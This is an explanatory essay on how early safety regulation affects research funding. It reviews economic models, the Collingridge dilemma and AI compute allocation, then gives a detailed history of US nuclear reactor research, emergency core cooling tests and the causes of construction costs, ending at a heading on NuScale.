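# Early Safety Regulation and Research Funding: How Rules for a New Technology Move Money

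## The argument against early safety rules, and the reply

Safety regulation is the set of binding rules that governments use to try to prevent harm from a technology. It includes product standards, licences, bans and the conditions that public funders attach to research money. Governments have often written such rules while a technology was still young, as with nuclear reactors in the 1950s, genetic engineering in the 1970s and artificial intelligence in the 2020s, and each time people have argued over how the rules would affect research. Critics hold that early rules divert money to paperwork and testing, and leave a field short of funds before anyone knows whether the danger is real. Defenders reply that a technology's course is easier to change in its early years, and that investors may prefer a field with known rules to one that a government might shut down after the first accident.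 Economists have built formal models of both positions, and the results depend largely on when in a project the cost of a rule falls and on what would have happened without the rule.

### Research, compliance work and safety research

Research funding is money for discovering or developing something new, and it can come from governments, firms, investors or charities. Statisticians use the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international handbook for measuring research, to decide what counts. Work qualifies only if it is novel, creative, systematic and uncertain in its outcome, and if others could reproduce or use the results.

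Compliance work is the testing, paperwork and staff time meant to satisfy a rule. Much of it does not count as research under the OECD's definition. A firm is doing research when it builds a prototype to find out whether an idea works at all, but not when it builds pre-production units to obtain a legal certificate. Similarly, a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug counts as research, but routine blood tests at a medical check do not.

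That drug programme is also safety research, meaning research that produces new knowledge about harms or how to prevent them, whether or not a rule requires it. If a regulator ordered the programme, it is compliance work as well, so the two categories overlap. Some compliance work is not safety research, such as the twentieth run of a standard test on a near-copy of an old product, which produces no new knowledge. Safety research can also happen without a rule, as when a university group studies a hazard that no government has regulated.

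The claim that rules "take money from research" is true of money that firms move from research into form-filling, but not of money they move from product development into safety research. A firm may well record both kinds of spending under the same heading, so a rise in reported research spending after a new rule is hard to interpret.

### Four ways a rule could starve research

Economists who worry about early rules often start from the view that markets already reward innovation too little. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, treat this as the usual case and warn that overly strong AI rules would make the problem worse and reduce experimentation. A rule can do this by adding fixed costs, causing delays, creating regulatory uncertainty, and diverting money and staff.

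A fixed compliance cost stays the same however small the project or its market. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, put the cost of an average environmental impact statement, a document that American law requires for many federal decisions, at $250,000 to $2 million. A pipeline company could easily absorb that sum, but a start-up with one product might not survive it. The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World's Next Tech Revolution* adds that large firms may lobby for rules because they can bear the cost and their younger rivals cannot. The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that has long preferred light regulation, but there is some independent support for the mechanism. *Regulation and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, 2025), a review of empirical studies for Britain's innovation agency, describes research into American and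 British drug firms between 1960 and 1980. Regulation lowered the research productivity of the smaller firms, while the larger ones gained because they faced less competition. The burden plainly changed who did the research, but it is harder to tell from that result whether it also reduced the total.

Delay costs firms money even when the paperwork is free. Under pre-market approval, a firm may not sell its product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. While the firm waits, it pays its staff, its patents run down, and its eventual revenue is worth less because it comes later. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah cite work finding that better approval procedures promoted innovation in China's drug industry, and economists have also measured what happens when a regulator relaxes its approval rules for medical devices. Such findings count against slow approval but do not show that requiring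 approval is a mistake.

Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what the rules will be or how long approval will take. Investors in a new technology already don't know whether it will work or whether people will buy it. Uncertainty about the law gives them another reason to wait, and those who can wait often do. This complicates the critics' argument against early rules, because investors can be as uncertain when a government has written no rules as when it is writing them.

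Crowding out occurs when spending on one thing reduces spending on another because budgets or skilled people are limited. One British study in the same review, covering 2000 to 2006, found that strict environmental regulation reduced the optimal level of investment in non-environmental innovation. The trade-off is starker in AI laboratories because their scarcest input, chips, can be counted. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among serving customers (45 percent in the reference case), developing stronger systems (50 percent) and making systems safer (5 percent). Any chip moved to safety must come from one of the other two uses.

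The laboratory could, however, free chips for safety work by serving fewer customers instead of cutting capability research. Gan finds that the cheaper choice depends on how much customers stand to gain from finishing the research early. Safety work can still crowd out capability research in this model, but when it does, progress slows less than proportionally. On Gan's assumptions, halving the chips for capability research cuts its pace by about 29 percent.

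Dickinson and Frazier add that if a law demands audits and disclosures but the agency has no experts to read them, the diverted money produces paperwork without improving understanding. They also stress that bad rules last, because a statute sets expectations, firms reorganise around it, and a compliance industry grows up with an interest in keeping it. They prefer liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens, to a requirement to seek permission beforehand. Where legislators insist on a statute, Dickinson and Frazier want an expiry date, a start date delayed until the agency is competent to enforce it, and a compulsory review of results. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulations*, takes the related position that research should come before rules, and points to car safety standards, which grew out of crash tests on actual designs. That sequence is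 sensible, but somebody has to pay for the crash tests, and a manufacturer that expects no rule may have little reason to pay for them voluntarily.

### The case for acting early

The best-known argument for early action, the Collingridge dilemma, is also a warning about it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge observed that a technology is easy to change in its first years, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

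Collingridge used the car as his example. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, anyone could have altered the design and use of cars in 1908, but no one could have foreseen smog, lead in petrol or dependence on oil. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but the technology had become entrenched. It was hard to change because many other things depended on it and would have to change too.

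Critics of early rules rely on the half of the dilemma about ignorance, as Dickinson and Frazier do when they remark that rules written before people understand a problem have little hope of solving it. Defenders rely on the other half, that a technology is hard to change once it is entrenched. Collingridge himself drew neither side's conclusion. He advised favouring technologies and decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply when they turn out to be wrong, a property he called corrigibility. In practice this meant small units rather than giant ones, short lead times, low fixed costs, and keeping several technical options open. He considered nuclear power and the American space shuttle inflexible because their large scale made mistakes slow and expensive to repair.

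Croy makes the good objection that flexibility costs money, and the developer must decide how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out how much the ability to correct it was worth. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of cars in general. Croy concludes that where little is known, it is sensible to keep at least some correctable designs in development. This implies that an early rule needs to be correctable too. An admirer of Collingridge and a critic such as Dickinson or Frazier could both accept an expiry date for such a rule.

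Entrenchment resembles what economists call path dependence, the tendency of early choices to persist because later investment builds on them. Joshua Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) gives the example of nuclear reactors, drawing on the economic historian Robin Cowan. After the Second World War, engineers could choose between reactors cooled by ordinary "light" water and those using heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy-water designs at first had lower running costs and probably better safety prospects. But the developers of nuclear submarines chose light water, private companies then adopted it for power stations, and research money followed the companies. Heavy-water designs fell behind outside Canada. Because this outcome began with a military customer's choice rather than a safety rule, it suggests that the direction of a young technology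 does not stay open for long even without regulation.

Politics also makes a technology's path harder to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how interest groups form around a technology, come to depend on its continued use, and obstruct later attempts to control it. Statutes attract such groups too, as Dickinson and Frazier say of compliance regimes. Path dependence is therefore a stronger argument for paying early attention to a technology's direction than for adopting any particular early rule.

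Another part of the reply is that a clear rule can ease investors' fear of a later ban. Investors in an unregulated field with visible dangers face the risk that something will go wrong and a government, under pressure, will close the field. Setting product requirements in advance removes some of that risk. It can also reassure buyers. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah cite research in which drug regulation encouraged innovation by certifying quality.

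Rules also create customers for safety research. Gans notes that when governments moved against ozone-destroying refrigerants and leaded petrol, they stimulated research into substitutes as well as their adoption. According to the British review, information security rules have had a similar effect on firms that make security products. Some economists even claim that strict rules can pay for themselves through innovation. The refrigerant and petrol rules came only after the harm was evident, so they show that rules can draw research money towards safer designs but offer little evidence about how early to introduce them.

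*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted AI safety research to have more priority, and treats this as a sign that firms spend too little on it. The survey suggests that experts see a gap, but it is weak evidence about the right level of spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that build on its system. In this model, requiring a minimum level of safety does not lower the firms' safety investment and can raise the provider's, but an overly strict requirement may drive the provider out of the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement, which real regulators do not have.

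### A worked example

A simple example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a project costs 20 million and has a 0.3 chance of technical success, in which case it pays 100 million. Its average return is 30 million, so its expected profit is 10 million. The table shows how that profit changes under different rules and with no rule.

| Situation | Calculation (millions) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
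| No rule and no risk of a ban | 0.3 × 100 − 20 | +10 |
| Compliance cost of 15, due at the start | 0.3 × 100 − 20 − 15 | −5 |
| Compliance cost of 15, due only after technical success | 0.3 × (100 − 15) − 20 | +5.5 |
| Two-year delay alone, at 10% a year | 0.3 × 100 ÷ 1.1² − 20 | about +4.8 |
| No rule, but a 20% chance of a later ban | 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 − 20 | +4 |

The project is not worth funding if the bill of 15 comes at the start, but it is if the bill comes only after success, because the seven projects in ten that fail then never pay it.

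The timing of the payment also affects how many smaller projects get funded. Without a rule, investors will back any project of this kind with a prize above about 67 million. If they must pay 15 million up front, the prize has to exceed about 117 million. If they pay only on success, it has to exceed about 82 million. The fixed-cost argument is therefore strongest against rules that demand full evidence before anyone knows whether the product works.

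The last row of the table supports the defenders' point. With a one-in-five chance of a later ban, the unregulated project is worth +4, compared with +5.5 under a clear rule with payment after success. But the rule helps only if it cuts the risk of a ban by more than 15 percentage points, because the compliance cost is 15 percent of the prize. If investors thought a ban only 10 percent likely, they would do better with no rule. If the clear rule also brought a two-year wait, the project would be worth only about +0.3. Whether a rule attracts or drives away investment therefore depends on its design and on what investors expect without it.

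These figures count only the investors' gains and losses. Suppose that success would also do 40 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is 12 million, so a project worth +10 million to its investors is worth −2 million to society as a whole. If a rule removed the harm entirely, at a compliance cost of 15 million after success, the project would be worth +5.5 million to society. Investors would lose 4.5 million from the rule, while society as a whole would gain 7.5 million. A fall in the private value of research therefore does not prove that a rule is bad.

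### Gans: two research paths and an unknown harm

Gans's model is about the direction of research. It has two rival versions of a general-purpose technology, A and B, and a range of industries, some better suited to A and some to B. A fixed pool of scientists is divided between the two versions. Adding scientists to a version raises its chance of advancing one step in a given period, but each additional scientist raises it by less. The model covers two periods, so a version can advance at most two steps.

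Either version may harm outsiders. At the start, the probability of harm, μ, is the same for both and no higher than one half, and the only way to find out whether a version is harmful is to use it. If a share *I* of industries uses A and no harm appears, the probability that A is harmful falls from μ to μ(1 − *I*) ÷ (μ(1 − *I*) + 1 − μ). For example, if μ is 30 percent and half of industries use A in the first period without harm, the probability falls to about 18 percent. If every industry uses A without harm, it falls to zero.

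Gans then assumes that the harm is greater than the value of one step of progress but less than the value of two. Suppose each step is worth 10 and the harm is 15, figures chosen here for convenience. After one advance, a harmful technology is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so people should abandon it. After a second, it is worth 20 − 15 = 5, so they should use it despite the harm.

Gans's most surprising result is that a planner who cares about total welfare might therefore put more scientists on A even when A has advanced and proved harmful while B has not advanced at all. A could become good enough to be worth its harm, whereas B starts from nothing and might be harmful too. With these numbers, the planner favours A whenever B's chance of being harmful exceeds one third. The market errs because scientists and users ignore harm to outsiders. Scientists also crowd into the leading version because each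 considers the average return there and overlooks the loss to the version they leave.

Gans next compares four instruments, each of which the regulator can use only after proof of harm:

- A ban on research comes out worst. It stops A from improving, yet industries go on using the existing A, at −5.
- A ban on use does better. Nobody pays for research on something they cannot sell, so the scientists leave A just as they would under a research ban, but the harmful use stops as well.
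- A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use. It drives out the one-step A and leaves room for a two-step A, so some scientists keep working on it. Its weakness is that users of B pay nothing while B's harm remains unproven, which tilts research too far towards B.
- Liability does at least as well as the tax, because users of B know they will have to pay if B turns out to be harmful, and take that into account beforehand.

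The ranking favours critics of early restrictions, within limits that Gans partly spells out. A firm cannot pay more than it has, so if a one-step technology earns 10 and does 15 of damage, liability covers only part of the harm and people will use the technology too much. If the harm exceeds the value of both steps together, say 25 against 20, no progress within the model can make up for it, which strengthens the case for bans. If laboratory research could reveal the harm before anyone used the technology, there would also be a reason for caution that the main model lacks.

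Two further assumptions matter more for the dispute over timing. First, both industries and scientists in the model can switch between A and B at no cost in the second period. This removes the entrenchment that makes late control expensive in Collingridge's account and in the reactor story Gans opens with. Second, the model makes first use worthwhile on average, so a regulator has nothing to do in the first period. Gans shows that making people pay for harm usually works better than prohibition once the harm has come to light, provided they can still change course. The four instruments do not include pre-market approval, perhaps the most common form of early safety rule.

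### Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus: who should look for the harm?

In Gans's model, harm is discovered through use. In practice, somebody usually has to spend money looking for it. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, model a firm that divides one fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its possible harm. Investigation therefore crowds out development: the more the firm investigates, the more likely it is to learn the truth about the harm, and the less likely it is to have a product at all. As a real example, they cite OpenAI, which promised 20 percent of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, but did not provide them and later disbanded the team.

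The regulator in the model can act only once the product is on the market. If the harm is known by then, the regulator may ban the product or allow it in return for a fine no larger than the firm's profit. If the harm is unknown, the regulator may pay for an investigation of its own. If the investigation fails, the regulator may try to ban the product without proof, if the law permits. The regulator looks after consumers and gives no weight to the firm's profit, except where a fine transfers some of it.

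Sometimes the firm should not investigate at all. If the regulator can study the product cheaply, it is wasteful for the firm to risk the invention by spending on the same question. The firm's research is most valuable when outsiders would find the technology hard to assess, as they often do with a new one.

The central result is that a legal regime under which the regulator acts efficiently also removes the firm's reason to investigate. In an invented example, a product is worth 40 to consumers and earns the firm 60 in profit, for a total of 100. If people expect a harm of 30, or even 70, it is efficient to leave the product on sale while the harm is unproven. The firm then keeps its 60 if it doesn't investigate, and any discovery can only lead to a fine or a ban.

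If the expected harm is 120, the efficient course is to ban the product unless someone shows that the true figure is below 100. The firm has no incentive to investigate, even though such proof would save its product, because the fines must take its entire profit to give the regulator the right incentive for its own investigation. A firm that proves the harm is only 80 keeps its product on the market but hands over all 60 of its earnings in fines.

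To get the firm to investigate, the law has to make the regulator act in ways that are inefficient after the fact. Figueroa and colleagues show that this is possible when the expected harm exceeds the benefit to consumers. The law should let the regulator ban a product without proof, limit the regulator's own resources for investigation, and keep fines below the maximum. In the example, a fine of 45 on a product with a proven harm of 80 leaves consumers with a net gain of 5 (40 − 80 + 45), so the regulator allows the sale. The firm keeps 15, which gives it a reason to pay for an investigation. When the expected harm is smaller than the consumer benefit, no such arrangement works, because the firm knows the regulator would never ban the product.

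The threat of a ban can therefore create demand for safety research inside firms, as defenders of early rules say. But if an unproven product earns nothing, as is roughly the case under pre-market approval, the firm in the model does more safety research than is efficient. In the simplest case, where the chance of technical success equals the share of the budget spent on development, the firm spends half its budget on studying harm, which halves its chance of having a product.

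The model leaves out some things that could soften this. Its firms cannot redesign a product after finding a fault, although in many industries that is the main reason to look for one. They also cannot hide what they find, and secrecy would change the incentives in both directions. Figueroa and colleagues still give more specific practical advice than most in this debate. They say regulators who struggle to understand a technology should put the burden of proof on the firm and be lenient with a firm that brings forward evidence against its own product.

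### What evidence would separate the two positions

Since theory allows either result, the dispute depends on measurement. Funding for a young technology rises and falls for many reasons, so a slump after a new rule proves little by itself. A fair test needs a comparison group of similar firms, products or countries that the rule did not cover, observed over the same years. It should begin well before the rule takes effect, because investors react to drafts and rumours. It should also track where the money goes. If a rule moves 10 million in research funding from one country to its neighbour, the difference between the two changes by 20 million, even though the world's total stays the same.

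Researchers also need data on both total funding and how it is divided. For example, an industry might spend 100 million a year on research, with 90 million going to new products and 10 million to safety. After a rule takes effect, it might report 110 million, with 75 million going to new products, 15 million to safety research and 20 million to compliance work. A defender of the rule could say that spending rose by a tenth and safety research by half, while a critic could say that product research fell by a sixth and that the industry is counting paperwork as science. Both would be right, but readers would need the breakdown to see this. Researchers also need a breakdown by firm size, since the fixed-cost channel could drive small companies out of a field without changing total funding.

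Studies of innovation also tend to leave out harm. Counts of patents or new products fall whenever a rule stops anything, including the project worth +10 to its backers and −2 to society. Judging a rule by output alone therefore assumes that everything it stopped was worth having. Harms are harder to count, because an accident that a rule prevented leaves no record and some damage takes decades to appear. Comparing injury rates, contamination levels or product withdrawals in regulated and unregulated groups can at least narrow the range of estimates.

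Little existing research meets this standard. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah find that most studies examine one kind of regulation in one established industry, such as environmental rules in manufacturing or drug rules in pharmaceuticals, and that few look at emerging sectors.

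## Nuclear power in the United States: reactor research and licensing costs

People who think safety rules can stifle a technology often cite American nuclear power. From 1954 until the end of 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission was legally required to both promote and regulate civilian reactors, and it owned the national laboratories where most reactor research took place. During this period, it moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to its plans for a new type of reactor. Congress then split the commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. After the split, plants became far more expensive to build, and researchers still disagree about how much of the increase was due to safety rules.

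### How light water won

The navy's preference for reactors cooled by ordinary water, which Gans uses to illustrate path dependence, passed to civilian power after the Eisenhower administration cancelled a reactor for an aircraft carrier because it would cost too much (Holl, Anders and Buck, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, 1986). The commission removed the naval features and turned the project into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Its 1954 research programme also included a boiling-water reactor, a breeder, a reactor with its fuel in solution and one cooled by sodium, but Shippingport was by far the largest item. It was the quickest way to get a full-scale plant running, though it had no chance of producing electricity at a competitive price.

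Private companies wanted the government to carry some of the risk. The commission lent them fuel and opened its laboratories to them, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act promised up to $500 million in compensation for an accident, beyond what private insurers would cover, and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Critics of prior approval, such as Dickinson and Frazier, recommend liability as the alternative, but reactor manufacturers demanded protection from it, so safety had to depend more on licensing and less on the fear of lawsuits.

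By 1962 the commission regarded light-water reactors as nearly competitive and planned to limit further government development to fuel and components. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a 515-megawatt plant from General Electric at a fixed price. Within four years utilities had bought 75 large nuclear plants. General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors at a loss to win the market, according to *The Shaw Effect*, a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's own history.

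The commission tried to keep other designs in development. In 1964 it asked industry for proposals for "advanced converters", reactors that would use fuel more efficiently than light-water ones. It received four proposals and accepted two, but industry built only one of the reactors, a gas-cooled design in Colorado. The programme ended within four years. Holl and colleagues attribute this to tight budgets and to competition from light-water plants and the breeder, and do not cite safety rules as a cause.

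Reactor size also increased faster than operating experience. In 1967 utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, but the largest reactor with an operating record produced about 255. Designers had to extrapolate reliability and safety from smaller reactors.

### Milton Shaw and the breeder

A breeder reactor makes more fuel than it consumes. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that light-water reactors mainly burn. A breeder surrounds its core with uranium-238, the most common form, which absorbs neutrons from the core and turns into plutonium that can fuel other reactors. In the 1960s the commission expected uranium-235 to run short, and its leaders saw the breeder as a nearly endless source of energy.

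Milton Shaw, an engineer who had worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover in the navy's reactor programme, became the commission's director of reactor development in late 1964. A year later, at Shaw's urging, the commission made the liquid-metal fast breeder, a reactor cooled by molten sodium, its highest priority. The federal government spent $682 million on it from 1969 to 1972, and the breeder's share of all federal energy research rose from 37 to 45 percent. Over the same years, annual spending on the rest of civilian fission fell from about $145 million to $91 million.

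Even these figures may understate the breeder's share, because by one estimate the commission had diverted many of its general reactor and safety programmes to breeder problems without counting them in the breeder's budget. The best evidence that safety money was diverted comes from Walker (1992), *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that draws on the old commission's internal records. Spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while spending on breeder safety reached $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970. Shaw cut the light-water safety budget to keep the breeder on schedule, although he knew that important questions about light-water safety were still open.

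The Vietnam War and Lyndon Johnson's social programmes had squeezed the federal budget, so Shaw had less money to distribute than the commission had requested. The White House budget office also asked why the commission needed to spend more on safety research if it was licensing reactors because it judged them safe. The commission replied that it had mostly issued construction permits, and that many problems remained to be solved before the plants could run. That was true, but it meant that companies were building plants before the safety evidence was complete.

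Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, goes further than Walker. Rofer, a chemist who worked at Los Alamos when Shaw's office closed the laboratory's reactor division, argues that concentrating on the breeder ended promising work on other designs and left dangerous gaps in knowledge about light-water plants. The loss of alternatives is well documented. Rofer's suggestion that continued research might have prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 is much more speculative, since operators' mistakes contributed heavily to the first and a tsunami to the second.

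The breeder reactor had little success in the United States. It cost more than planned, prospectors found more uranium, and President Carter deferred its commercial use in 1977 because he feared that trade in plutonium would spread nuclear weapons. Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant in 1983.

### The dispute over emergency core cooling

If a light-water reactor loses its water, the chain reaction stops, because it depends on neutrons slowed by the water. But the radioactive products in the fuel still give off heat, enough in a large reactor to melt the core. By 1966 the commission's experts had realised that a molten core might break through the containment building, the steel and concrete shell meant to keep radioactivity in. Safety therefore came to depend on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a main pipe breaks, but nobody had tested such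 a system in a working reactor.

The commission planned to run the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, in which engineers would deliberately break a pipe in a 50-megawatt reactor in the Idaho desert. They first hoped to do so in the winter of 1968. In 1965 they had to redesign the reactor for a different metal casing around the fuel, because the commercial plants had changed theirs. In 1967 the commission changed the purpose of the experiment from watching a core melt to testing whether emergency cooling would prevent it. Shaw then insisted that the test reactor meet strict quality standards, which the scientists in Idaho thought absurd for a machine they meant to damage, and construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970.

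Some of the laboratory's staff believed that Shaw was diverting money from the project to the breeder, but Walker says that tight budgets may not have been the main reason for the delay. The effect of the cuts on smaller experiments is clearer, because the contractor suspended tests and laid off researchers.

The commission's regulatory staff needed the results but had no research budget of its own and depended on Shaw's division. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, repeatedly asked for research on core melting but was largely ignored. Reactor manufacturers paid for some tests of their own systems but refused to take on more. They considered their designs safe enough and thought the commission should pay to settle any doubts it had raised. A firm in the model by Figueroa and colleagues would behave the same way, since it gains little from investigating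 a harm when the regulator is unlikely to ban the product.

In November and December 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling. They used an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The tests showed that the calculations behind commercial emergency cooling systems could be badly wrong, but they did not prove that those systems would fail, because the model had only one cooling loop and real plants had two to four.

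Scientists at Oak Ridge, another national laboratory, had meanwhile found that the metal casing around the fuel could turn brittle well below the 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,480 Celsius) that manufacturers considered safe. It became brittle in 35 minutes at 1,950 degrees and in two minutes at 2,500 degrees. If the casing shattered, the debris could stop water from circulating at all.

The commission tried to keep these results quiet, at first even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It informed the committee only after two members had heard about the problem on a visit to the Idaho site, and the *Washington Post* then reported the failed tests on 26 May 1971. Around this time, the head of the regulators' task force learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT were likely to lose their jobs, and that the contractor had dismantled the small test model and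 had no money to rebuild it. The commission's chairman then called the budget office to ask for the safety money back. The office offered $2 million, but a senior official thought the commission needed another $30 million to $40 million.

On 19 June 1971 the commission issued interim rules with immediate effect, without waiting for new experiments or for its task force to finish. After a loss of coolant, the casing could not exceed 2,300 degrees and no more than 1 percent of it could react with water or steam. Designers also had to assume that none of the emergency water would reach the core during the first rush of steam. More than fifty applications were under review. Some plants would have to run below full power to comply, with an estimated reduction of 7 or 8 percent at two reactors in Florida. The oldest plants had until July 1974 to improve their systems.

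Because the commission had licensed plants first and postponed the research, the rules applied to plants that utilities had already ordered, begun to build or finished. If LOFT had run on its original schedule, designers would have had at least some of the answers before most of those plants were built. The tests might still have produced unwelcome surprises, but revising designs would have cost less than altering existing plants.

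The interim rules did not settle the argument either. The Union of Concerned Scientists, formed in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, published a report calling for a halt to new operating licences, and some of the government's own scientists privately shared its doubts. Public hearings on the rules lasted about a year and a half, and the final version lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees. LOFT's first test with a nuclear core took place in December 1978, ten years late. Walker notes that the remaining questions about emergency cooling proved solvable with time, money and effort.

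This episode does not fit well with the claim that rules take money away from research. Safety research shrank while the commission was licensing plants freely, and the money went to a technology that the commission's leaders wanted to promote. The prospect of stricter rules made them ask for the safety research money back. But the critics' complaint about regulatory uncertainty does apply to what followed. Utilities had to finish their plants under different assumptions from those they had when they signed the contracts, and nobody could tell them when the rules would stop changing.

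### What drove construction costs

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed study of the later cost increases, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They found that the average construction cost of 107 American plants more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled, whereas most technologies get cheaper with experience. To check whether the average hid designs that had become cheaper, they separately examined the four standard designs that had been built in large numbers. Costs rose in all four, and in three the first plant was the cheapest.

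They then took one common Westinghouse design and divided its cost into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the fuel storage building, for the years 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs made up 72 percent of the increase. These are the costs of engineering offices, supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, rather than the labour and materials that go into the plant itself. The government database behind the figures listed several causes, including new safety rules, designers' hurried reactions to them, rework, inflexible quality checks and poor morale, but not how much each had contributed.

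Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building to get closer to the causes. In their model, the direct cost of each part is its volume multiplied by the installed cost per cubic metre. The installed cost is the price of the material plus the cost of labour, which is the hourly wage divided by the volume a worker can install in an hour. If a worker earns $60 an hour and places a fifth of a cubic metre of concrete in that time, labour costs $300 per cubic metre. If the worker places half as much, labour costs $600 per cubic metre, even though the wage and design are the same.

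Between 1976 and 1987, the reactor containment design stayed the same, but workers installed about 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour. This was partly because inspectors interrupted work and rules required more documents and tests, and partly because of ordinary bad management. A survey of construction workers found that they were unproductive for three quarters of their scheduled hours, often because tools or materials had not arrived or too many crews were working in the same place.

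A new design was the main cause of the cost increase from 1987 to 2017. Westinghouse separated the steel shell from the concrete around it so that air could flow between them and cool the reactor without pumps or operators. The shell had to be five times as thick, and the thicker steel alone accounted for 70 percent of the increase.

Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the increase in the containment building's direct cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction. They attribute about another 30 percent to research and design changes, and the rest to declining performance on site that no rule had directly required. The first figure covers only the containment building, which made up 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in the years studied, though people often quote it as the share of nuclear costs due to regulation. It also leaves out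 safety rules that raised costs through the design, and the separated steel shell is plainly a safety feature, whether a regulator or Westinghouse wanted it more. The true share for a whole plant could be higher or lower.

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared two model plants of the same type, both entering service in 1987. The well-run plant cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months, while the typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98. They attributed 22 percent of the extra cost and 13 percent of the extra time to the regulator. They attributed the largest share of the extra cost, about 41 percent, to designers and managers.

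These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. It attributes all rework caused by unfinished designs to the regulator, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered many changes during construction in the 1970s and 1980s. The comparison also leaves out any costs that rules added to both plants, so it measures the cost of disruption but little of the cost of strict rules themselves. It is still useful in the dispute over early regulation, because disruption is the cost that earlier and steadier rules might have avoided.

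Early studies of nuclear construction costs concentrated on the United States and France. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected figures for 349 reactors in several countries and found "no inherent cost escalation trend" in the technology. If that is right, costs rose in the United States for reasons specific to the country, and regulation may be one of them.

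Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accused Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of choosing data selectively and of including early demonstration reactors that are a poor guide to commercial plants. They also objected to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. This objection has some force where delay is the issue, because overnight costs don't include the interest that delay adds. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $1 billion, which the owner borrows at 10 percent and spends evenly over the construction period. The total owed on completion is about $1.35 billion if construction takes six years and about $1.87 billion if it takes twelve. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between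 estimates and final costs.

Leaving out interest can help either side. It makes nuclear power look cheaper, as Koomey and colleagues complained, but it also hides much of the cost that regulatory delay can add.

Nordhaus later drew a stronger conclusion from the same data in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power and lighter regulation of it. Nordhaus points to two sudden jumps in American costs. Plants completed after the rule changes of the early 1970s cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones and took over two years longer. Plants under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times the earlier level and took 2.2 times as long.

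The timing is suggestive, but the second comparison has a flaw. A plant that was running late in 1979 for any reason, such as bad management or falling demand for electricity, was more likely to end up in the "after" group than one that had gone smoothly. That group would look slow and expensive even if the accident had changed nothing. This bias can hardly explain a near-tripling, given the hundreds of new requirements that followed the accident, but it means the 2.8 does not measure what the rules cost.

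A federal appeals court ruling complicates the first jump. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, the court held that the commission had to consider all of a plant's environmental effects, not just radiation. Licensing nearly stopped while the commission rewrote its procedures. Much of the delay concerned matters such as warm water flowing into rivers, so it is more a cost of environmental review than of reactor safety.

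Regulators also wrote some safety rules in response to accidents. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through a room full of cables, they introduced new fire protection rules. Even the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* accepts that experience justified at least some of the standards and that the effect of rules is hard to separate from that of management and design. It considers changes during construction the worst cases.

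These studies all measure the cost of building plants, and none tracks research budgets. Construction costs affect research because a company will spend money on a new reactor only if it expects to sell some. From the 1990s to 2020, American utilities began just two nuclear projects, and they abandoned one in 2017 after spending $9 billion. To the extent that safety rules caused this weak demand, they also help explain why private money for new reactor designs was scarce for so long.

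### NuScale's $500 million

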